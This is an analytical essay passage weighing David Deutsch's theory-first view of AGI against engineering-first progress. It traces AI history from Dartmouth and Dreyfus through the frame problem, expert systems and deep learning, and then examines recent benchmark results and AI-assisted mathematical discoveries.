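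Deutsch thinks AGI is like this. He describes every program to date as a "Totally Obedient Moron" and denies that adding predetermined functions to programs will eventually produce generality. In "Creative Blocks" he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* disagreed, citing Bayesian networks and some kinds of neural network as important advances. By contrast, nobody disputed that Newcomen's engine raised water. The engineering-first side says that AI's partial success is plain, since today's systems do many human tasks, some well and some badly, and each generation does better.

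A visible improvement can also be in the wrong thing. In 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew an airship round the Eiffel Tower in about half an hour. Two years later, the Wrights' longest flight on their first day lasted 59 seconds. Anyone who judged flying machines by time in the air would have chosen the airship, but improving airships would never have produced an aeroplane. Deutsch could argue that exam scores are misleading in the same way. But a researcher might notice that exams measure the wrong thing without needing a new theory of knowledge, since the Wrights saw the difference between the two machines without a new theory of flight.

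A commenter on Howes's essay describes the steam engine as an example of what Deutsch calls a jump to universality, since people developed it to pump mines and it became a source of power for almost any industry. Howes replies that this breakthrough came with Watt's engine, more than half a century after Newcomen's. On either account, engineers achieved it by improving a pump that already paid for itself.

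The reactor suggests how researchers could approach a jump gradually without noticing. Turing used the comparison in 1950. He wrote that most minds seem to be like a reactor below the critical size, because an idea put into them produces less than one idea in return, and he asked whether a machine could be made to pass that threshold. If he was right, the useful theory would tell researchers what to count, as Fermi counted neutrons. Without it, they might work for years on systems that were no closer, or be very close without knowing. They could still cross the threshold by accident if they had some other reason to keep building in the right direction. Nobody had such a reason to stack uranium and graphite before 1939, but AI companies can sell each improved model whether or not it is a step towards AGI.

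## What the history of AI research shows

For roughly the first thirty years of AI research, most researchers began with an idea of how thinking works and tried to write it into programs. Most now train networks to learn the procedures from data. The theory-first and engineering-first camps both claim support from this history.

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which proposed a two-month workshop for ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The proposal was based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues thought slow computers were a smaller obstacle than "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

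The writer Robert Wright told Yascha Mounk in an interview that this premise "turned out not to be right", because engineers have built machines that resemble the mind without understanding the mind. That is a little unfair, because nobody has refuted the conjecture, which is only that a precise description is possible, not that it has to come first. Most early researchers did, however, put the description before the machine.

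The proposal also listed "neuron nets" as a topic, and it suggested that creative thinking might be ordinary competent thinking plus some randomness guided by intuition. This leaves the hard part, guiding the randomness, to intuition. Still, an LLM picks each token at random from probabilities it has learned, which could fairly be called guided randomness.

Early results were encouraging. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem.

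### Dreyfus and the alchemists

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess this work. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus described a pattern of quick success, bold forecasts and then silence. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and gained little beyond automatic dictionaries.

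Rahimi later used the word "alchemy" for methods that work although nobody knows why. Dreyfus's comparison was harsher, because some real successes, such as distilling mercury from what looked like dirt, kept the alchemists trying for centuries to turn lead into gold by methods that could never do it.

Dreyfus thought AI researchers made a similar mistake by assuming that all thinking consists of operations on separate, unambiguous facts. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past races. But it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program can't check every such possibility, because there is no end to them, but if it ignores them all, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Dreyfus argued that people keep these possibilities at the edge of consciousness without listing them.

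He sorted intelligent activities by how well he expected digital computers to do them:

| Activity | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word dictionaries, mazes | Good |
| Simple formal systems | Logic, draughts | Good |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go | Limited success |
| Non-formal behaviour | Natural language, riddles, distorted patterns | Out of reach |

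The last two forecasts were wrong. Dreyfus lost a chess game to a program called Mac Hack in 1967, and computers now beat the best players at both chess and Go. They also translate, answer riddles and recognise faces. AI researchers never accepted his argument, and Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

Dreyfus was much closer to the truth about methods. He wrote in his table that people learn non-formal skills from well-chosen examples and not from rules, and neural networks learned to translate and recognize faces from examples after rules had failed. He also quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with patterns, concepts and "vague similarities". Dreyfus thought such a machine couldn't be digital. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a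 brain, but thought the equations would take far too long to solve. He didn't foresee that a network much simpler than a brain, simulated on digital chips, might be enough.

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus blamed AI's troubles on its philosophy. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* summarizes his view that AI rested on an incoherent rationalist philosophy and ignored common-sense knowledge that nobody could program. In *Machine Translation*, Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger have since restated his challenge for present-day translation systems.

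This episode supports the theory-first camp on one point, that a mistaken view of knowledge can hold up a field for decades. It doesn't establish Deutsch's stronger claim that building AGI requires a new philosophical theory. The people who got past the mistake mostly did so by building different systems, without adopting Dreyfus's philosophy or anyone else's. Dreyfus and Deutsch also differ on what the early programs lacked, with Dreyfus stressing everyday skill and Deutsch explanation.

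### A robot, a wagon and a bomb

Some AI researchers agreed that they needed philosophy and tried to supply it. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and the heuristic part finds those solutions. They thought most researchers had worked on the heuristic part, and they took up the epistemological one.

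In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes argued that AI research could proceed even though philosophers had failed to agree in 2,500 years. Anyone who sets out to build an intelligent program, they argued, has to assume that a physical world exists and that the senses give information about it, and these assumptions exclude most philosophy as irrelevant. They also held that a theory of knowledge is too vague to accept if no one could, even in principle, write a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it.

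McCarthy and Hayes soon found a problem with their own theory. They wanted a program to prove, in formal logic, that a plan would work. In their example, one person looks up another's number in the phone book and then dials it. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add this as a premise. They called the general difficulty the frame problem.

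The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red box blue and then moves it into the garden, the program can't infer that the box in the garden is blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. With 100 possible actions and 500 properties, a programmer might have to write almost 50,000 statements about what doesn't change.

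The obvious remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic can't express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians therefore invented systems in which a new premise can remove a conclusion. One early system failed on a story in which somebody loads a gun, waits and fires at a victim. It supported the conclusion that the gun had unloaded itself during the wait as strongly as the conclusion that the victim had died, because each involved one exception to the rule.

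Later methods avoid this. One of them, developed by the logician Ray Reiter, uses a single statement for each property. For example, a box is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action didn't paint it another colour. The programmer then needs about 500 statements instead of 50,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

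Philosophers had meanwhile found a wider problem behind it. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduced this wider problem with a story about three robots. Each robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room where a time bomb is about to go off.

1. The first robot works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery with it. It does so, but the bomb is also on the wagon. The robot knew this and failed to draw the conclusion.
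2. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes.
3. The third robot can label each consequence relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, busily listing thousands of consequences to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

Reiter's method makes the facts shorter to write down, but it wouldn't save the third robot, which also has to find the few that matter before time runs out. Which facts matter depends on what the robot is doing. If it takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it needs to know that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to know that the shelf is bare. Dreyfus saw a regress here, because to judge what is relevant the robot has to recognise which situation it is in, and for that it must first pick out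 the relevant features.

Dennett called the frame problem a "new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers had missed. Hume explained learning by habits that link one idea to another, but he didn't have to say how a mechanism could form useful links without getting lost among useless ones. Dennett compared such philosophers to people who explain a conjuror's trick by saying that he only appears to saw the lady in half, and who consider it someone else's job to explain how he creates that appearance.

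So in this case philosophers learned from engineers. McCarthy agreed in private notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), that understanding the mind requires thinking about actual mechanisms, though he added that philosophers needn't spend much time writing programs. Deutsch's supporters can answer that the engineers did hit a philosophical problem, as he would expect. That doesn't settle whether AI had to wait for a philosophical solution, but later systems provide some evidence.

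### Expert systems and Cyc

In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers set aside the goal of general intelligence and wrote expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow subject. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, had about 600 rules for diagnosing and treating blood infections and meningitis. In a blind test published in 1979, experts approved 65 per cent of its prescriptions for meningitis, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of the Stanford medical faculty.

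The medical program MYCIN contained no concept of a patient. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the disease first. MYCIN had no rule for treating the diarrhoea at once, as a doctor would know to do.

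The rules were also expensive to maintain. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON to check that customers' orders included the right parts, and it saved the company millions of dollars a year. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and DEC's staff had to change about half of them every year. The market for such systems shrank soon afterwards.

Douglas Lenat thought expert systems failed because they lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write it down. His staff entered facts too obvious for an encyclopaedia, such as that people stay dead once they die and that a glass of water should stay upright. Lenat hoped that after about a decade Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. More than thirty years later, after more than a thousand person-years of work, it had over 20 million statements and rules, and people were still adding knowledge by hand.

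Cyc's staff also had to deal with context. "There are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire" are both reasonable statements, but they contradict each other. The team divided the knowledge into thousands of "microtheories", such as one for the real world and another for Bram Stoker's novel. That works if the program can tell which microtheory applies, so Dreyfus's regress arises again.

The engineering-first camp sees Cyc as a large-scale example of Sutton's bitter lesson. Deutsch's supporters explain Cyc's failure differently. In the Oxford Martin School text, Deutsch quotes Popper's claim that "there is no such thing as instruction from without", and applies it to programming an AGI as well as to teaching children. On this view, Lenat was trying to put knowledge into a system that couldn't create any. Both explanations fit Cyc. But Popper's claim, read strictly, also implies that a network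 can't get common sense from other people's sentences, and today's LLMs answer most of the everyday questions that Lenat's team worked on. A Popperian would have to reply either that the network makes and corrects its own guesses during training, in which case it is doing some of what Popper described, or that it doesn't really have the knowledge.

### Chomsky and Norvig

Researchers in speech and translation turned away from rules earlier than most. At IBM in the late 1980s, a group began translating French into English with Bayes' rule. For a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

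P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor measures how likely the sentence is as English. The second measures how well its words match the French, and the group estimated it from the records of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both languages. For "la maison bleue", the words of "the house blue" and "the blue house" match about equally well, but the first factor is higher for "the blue house". The program can therefore choose the right word order without being given a rule about where English adjectives go.

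The linguist Noam Chomsky thought work of this kind missed the point of science. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he said that some statistical methods had engineering successes, but that approximating data without analysing them was a strange idea of success. He compared it to studying bees by filming swarms and collecting statistics until one could predict what the next swarm would do, whereas a biologist wants to know why bees behave as they do.

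Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He pointed out that search engines, speech recognition and machine translation all depended on trained statistical models. He also thought we could learn something about language from the models, since language is messier than rules suggest. For example, English schoolchildren learn "i before e except after c", but Norvig found that "cie" was nearly three times as common as "cei" in a very large collection of text.

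He also had a good answer to one of Chomsky's older arguments. In 1957 Chomsky contrasted "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, with the same words in reverse order, which are ungrammatical. He claimed that a statistical model would treat the two alike because neither had ever occurred. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher.

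Norvig has clearly won the engineering argument, and some linguists go further. Mounk recalls the linguist Gašper Beguš arguing that LLMs are a strong counterexample to Chomsky's universal grammar, the theory that people are born with structures that limit what human languages can be like. LLMs learn the grammar of English and Mandarin without any such structures. This doesn't refute the theory for children, who learn from a tiny fraction of the text that LLMs are trained on.

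A model that translates well still isn't a theory of language, so Chomsky's distinction remains. It is close to Deutsch's distinction between explaining and predicting. But Chomsky was talking about what counts as science, and he accepted that the methods could produce useful machines. The theory-first view requires the further claim that machines built this way can't do science themselves.

### Three networks that changed the field

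In October 2012, the month "Creative Blocks" appeared, a network later called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Programs had five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. By 2015 the best network's error rate was 3.6 per cent, lower than the roughly 5 per cent of a person who had practised for the test.

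In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs with two graphics processors made for video games. Most of its principles dated from the 1980s. The engineering-first camp likes this case because the missing ingredients were data and computing, as Goertzel had said that year about AGI. The theory-first camp can point to a 2013 experiment in which researchers changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, and AlexNet then classified a school bus as an ostrich, so what it had learned about buses differed from what people know about them.

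DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. One network, first trained on about 30 million positions from human games, suggested moves. Another estimated who was winning, and a search worked out the consequences of possible moves. Half a century earlier, Dreyfus had written that a good Go player needs "global intuition and detailed counting out". AlphaGo's design roughly fits that description, though Dreyfus thought no digital computer could supply the intuition.

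In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. It began with random moves and improved by playing 4.9 million games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It also rediscovered openings that people had taken centuries to develop, then dropped some of them for better ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained system can only rearrange what people put into its data.

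But this is consistent with Deutsch's argument about testable objectives, because the rules of Go settle who has won. There is also reason to doubt how well such systems understand the game. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15 with a plan that other researchers' software had found. While drawing the program's moves to other parts of the board, he slowly surrounded a ring of its stones, which a strong human player would have noticed.

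In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. In OpenAI's tests it got every two-digit addition right, about 80 per cent of three-digit additions and about 9 per cent of five-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1 per cent of them, so GPT-3 hadn't memorised most of the answers. But it hadn't fully learned to add, since someone who understands carrying can add numbers of any length.

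GPT-3's common sense was also patchy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Later models avoid mistakes this simple and can add five-digit numbers correctly. Scaling and further training fixed both problems without a theory of arithmetic or common sense.

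Some researchers in the 1960s defined intelligence as the ability to predict a sequence from its past. McCarthy and Hayes rejected this approach in 1969. They objected that someone would first have to turn experience into a sequence, which they thought harder than anything the predictors were attempting. A person watching football predicts something like "that team is getting tired", not every flicker of light. Their objection was sound for camera input, but it applies much less to text, because a person who writes that a team is tiring has already turned the match into concepts. LLMs, which learn to predict text, therefore depend a good deal on concepts that people have already formed. This helps explain their success, but leaves open how well they would do where nobody has found the right concepts yet.

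### Solved, bypassed or still there

Dennett's third robot failed because it considered facts one at a time, whereas a transformer scores every earlier token in the passage for each new token. It computes the scores by multiplying lists of numbers, then turns them into weights that add up to 1. The higher a token's weight, the more it influences the next step. With 100,000 earlier tokens, each part of the network that does this scoring makes 100,000 small calculations, but the chips do huge numbers of them at once. Training shapes which tokens score high, without any hand-written rules for relevance.

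The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the wider problem as one about the sentence-like representations used in classical AI. An LLM doesn't keep a list of sentences about the world, so the problem doesn't arise for it in that form. The article adds that some philosophers think a version of the problem also affects neural networks.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests LLMs on the frame problem with a written prompt. This is a useful start, but a short prompt contains little irrelevant information, so the models avoid most of the sorting that defeated the third robot. Dennett's story may also have been in their training data. In a 2024 test, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems, for instance that five of the kiwis someone had picked were small. Many models subtracted the five. The accuracy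 of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from about 95 per cent to 77. Those models are now two years old, and the better ones today complete jobs that involve thousands of files, most of them irrelevant.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that the frame problem has returned as a "prediction frame problem", in which a model remains limited to its training data and can't keep adapting as language and the world change. This is the problem of continual learning, which is serious but different from the problem that stopped Dennett's robots.

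Logicians solved the narrow problem, and engineers have worked around much of the wider one. Dennett's question of how people or machines find what is relevant still has no full answer, because nobody can explain in detail how the trained weights do it. This is the best example in the history of AI of engineers largely getting past a problem that philosophers thought deep without a philosophical answer. It can't settle whether engineers can do the same for creating explanations, because models learn from human writing, which is full of examples of people attending to what is relevant but has far fewer of people inventing a new theory, and usually records the theory without saying how they arrived at it.

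### "No progress whatever"

In the 2012 text on the Oxford Martin School site, Deutsch says that AGI research "has made no progress whatever" in six decades. He adds that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought people had stretched the term "AI" to cover game-playing programs, search engines and chatbots, and then had to add the "G" to refer to the original goal.

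Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, give an idea of how much has changed since then. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a sixtyfold rise in under two and a half years. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

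METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for two working days.

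FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the revision dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, though Epoch withheld some.

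Even with these cautions, AI has improved enormously, and the theory-first camp doesn't deny it. Velthoven and Marcus write that AI may well progress before anyone explains how people form explanations, but that we shouldn't expect this progress to lead to human creativity. They also recall Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food whenever it sees the farmer, until the day he kills it. Someone who extends METR's curve to AGI could be making the same mistake. Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knew, so a perfect score would be compatible with Deutsch's position.

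Almost any score would be consistent with the claim that progress in AI isn't progress towards AGI, because the claim doesn't specify a task or a date. By contrast, Dreyfus named chess, Go and natural language, so we can see where he went wrong. Simon gave a date for his chess prediction, so we know it came true thirty years late.

Deutsch's own theory suggests how to fix this. He expects a jump, so a system that hasn't made it should be unable to create explanations, however good its scores become. His supporters could choose a set of problems in advance that call for a new explanation and have no answer key, ranging from small puzzles about an invented world to open questions in science. They would have to say how judges will tell a new explanation from a borrowed one, and which kinds of system they expect to fail. The claim would be false if successive models trained in the present way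 solved more and more of these problems, starting with the small ones. If models solved none of them for years while their scores on ordinary tests kept rising, that would be good evidence for the claim.

The engineering-first camp should make a similar commitment by stating how much more computing, or how many more years, without such results would make its members look for a missing idea. They have missed deadlines since 1957, and each time they could say that the next computer would be fast enough.

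### Which philosophy the engineers used

Dennett calls AI "in large measure, philosophy" in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*. This is nearly true of the first period of AI research. Gottlob Frege, Russell and others had developed formal logic to find out what mathematics rests on, not to build anything. The Logic Theorist used that logic, and programmers still use it in databases and proof checkers.

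McCarthy and Hayes argued in 1969 against attaching probabilities to every statement, because people rarely have the information to work them out. MYCIN's designers invented "certainty factors" instead. If one rule supported a diagnosis with a factor of 0.6 and another with 0.5, the program combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This method can count the same evidence twice. If both rules respond to the same fever, the second adds no evidence, but the total still goes up. In the 1980s Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which can avoid this double counting by representing which facts depend on which. Philosophers such as Frank Ramsey had worked out the idea of probability as degree of belief half a century before, and Pearl found a way to compute with it. His later work on causation also took up a question from Hume.

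Search engines have a historical link to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who told philosophers to look at how people use words instead of asking what the words stand for. His student Margaret Masterman founded a language research unit in Cambridge. One of its members, Karen Spärck Jones, showed in 1972 that a search should give more weight to rare words than to common ones, and search engines later used this method.

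Philosophy contributed much less to deep learning. The main training method comes from calculus, the first networks came from people interested in the brain, and the inventors of the transformer wanted better translations. Philosophers mostly got involved afterwards, and old disagreements about language and cognition didn't prevent anyone from building LLMs. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the current dispute over whether LLMs think or merely match patterns to those disagreements.

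The philosophical ideas that helped AI research were ones that somebody had made exact enough to compute with. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) still held that AI needed many ideas that only philosophers had studied, but he added that some approaches to philosophy were helpful and others weren't. Deutsch accepts that nobody can yet write a program that makes good conjectures by following Popper's theory of knowledge, so the theory is still too vague by the standard that McCarthy and Hayes set in 1969.

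## What current systems have and have not discovered

Engineers have nevertheless built machines that discover things no person knew. If any of these discoveries is a new explanation, it is strong evidence against the theory-first view. To judge whether one is, we need to know who chose the problem, where the ideas came from, what checked the answer, and whether the result explains anything or only settles a question.

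An episode from October 2025 shows why the source of the ideas matters. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found published papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of Erdős's problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

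### A million guesses and one score

FunSearch was an early system that used an LLM to discover new mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Their best-known result is about the size of cap sets. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 points with eight coordinates that are each 0, 1 or 2. Three of these points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. With only two coordinates, the largest cap set has 4 of the 9 points. With eight, the largest known before FunSearch had 496 points.

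The system looked for a larger one like this:

1. People write a program that goes through the 6,561 points in order of priority and adds each one to the collection unless it would complete a line. They leave one short function to be filled in, the one that gives each point its priority.
2. The system takes two earlier versions of this function from a store and shows them to an LLM, with the better one second.
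3. The LLM writes a new version.
4. A computer runs the whole program with the new version and counts the points in the collection. That count is the score. Versions that crash or run too long drop out.
5. The rest go into the store, where those with high scores have a better chance of serving as models for the next guess. The store consists of several separate populations. From time to time the system wipes out the weaker half of them and restarts each from a good program in the other half, so that it doesn't waste its effort on poor lines of descent.

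After about a million guesses, one version produced a cap set of 512 points. Anyone can check this with a computer. Two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, rewrites whole programs instead of one function and can work towards several scores at once. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. The older method multiplies 2×2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8, so applying it twice to multiply 4×4 grids takes 7 × 7 = 49. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, group AlphaEvolve with the experiments in which a program scores every attempt.

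The loop looks like the middle of Popper's schema, with the LLM supplying tentative theories and the scoring program eliminating errors. The LLM's guesses are much better than random ones because it had learned from so much human code. It needed only a million tries, while someone typing at random would hardly ever produce a function that ran. This counts against the view that every search without a theory is like random typing.

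But FunSearch lacks both ends of the schema, because people chose the problem and the score, and nothing in the loop leads to a new problem. FunSearch can't judge whether cap sets are worth studying, or whether some other property of the collection is more interesting than its size. Deutsch distinguishes this kind of search, which has a predetermined objective, from thinking, so the 512-point cap set probably does little to challenge his view.

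We can learn more from the winning program than from a list of the 512 points, because the program is a method for constructing them. On a related problem, the researchers read a FunSearch program and noticed that its solution stayed the same under certain reshufflings of the coordinates. They limited the next search to solutions with that symmetry and got a better result. In this case, FunSearch found the method, and the researchers saw why it worked and how to use it.

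### Sixty-eight problems that Erdős left

A machine can also try to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a proof checker. Like maximising a count, this task has a definite test, but it is much less restrictive because the proof may use any idea in mathematics.

Bloom worked with Epoch AI to measure how often current models can settle open conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026, choosing ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

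GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. In less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 of them, on 56 other conjectures, failed.

One of the five dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". There are 16 ways to choose some, all or none of the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7, and each gives a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same property but a larger maximum. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers like this, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For 3, 5, 6 and 7 the fraction is 7/16, or about 0.44, and the best construction before 2026 got it down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as we like.

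Astra's proof constructs a series of matrices, or square grids of numbers, whose determinants shrink towards zero, and turns them into sets with the right property. Nobody had told Astra to use matrices; the idea came out of the search. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it more clearly in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, and found that version more natural.

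It is hard to say how new such ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Simple recall is unlikely, however, because no solution was known. Astra disproved another of the conjectures, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, and on a first look the disproofs seem to contain three different arguments.

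On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". Eight weeks later, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by a model the company hadn't made public. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI said the others could contain errors. Tao's complaint applies here too, since we can't work out a success rate without knowing how many problems the model tried. But the overlap with Bloom's list helps, because he had picked those problems before anyone knew which would be solved.

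### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

OpenAI's most famous claim involves the same unreleased model and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether these equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for either a proof that this never happens or an example in which it does.

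OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents an example in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, becomes long and thin, and speeds up without limit, though its energy stays finite.

By OpenAI's account, staff took up the problem on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. They assigned it to about 10,000 copies of the model, which could run code and exchange messages, and these agents produced a proof after 88 hours. Staff also guided the work by giving different groups of agents different versions of the question. When a smaller group settled a related question about fluids without friction, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result. Later, staff used software to gather the most useful insights from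 each group and share them with the others.

Some of the central ideas came from humans. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been adding together an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows to get one that blows up. Their combined flow needed a force that wasn't smooth, so it didn't meet the Clay Institute's conditions. The agents appear to have contributed a combination that works with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

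Part of the credit is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related questions with AI tools, including OpenAI's. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster says he believes OpenAI learned of their approach. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication. It considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

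The proof is new and very difficult, but it is a poor example of a machine devising its own line of research. The Clay Institute posed the question, two Spanish mathematicians found the strategy, and OpenAI's staff decided which results were promising enough to pursue.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In the known cases where a quantum computer is exponentially faster than an ordinary one, the input has some hidden pattern. In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that for yes-or-no questions about random bits, which almost never have a pattern, a quantum computer never needs exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary one.

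They turned this into a statement about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of outputting yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies substantially across random inputs, at least one bit has a large influence on it. An ordinary computer could then read that bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat. Each step removes some of the variation, and once little is left, the polynomial's average is a good estimate of its value on nearly every input.

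The low degree is essential. A majority vote of 1,001 random bits is equally likely to come out yes or no, so it varies as much as possible, yet changing any given bit alters the outcome in only about 2.5 per cent of cases. This example doesn't contradict the conjecture because the polynomial for a majority vote has a very high degree.

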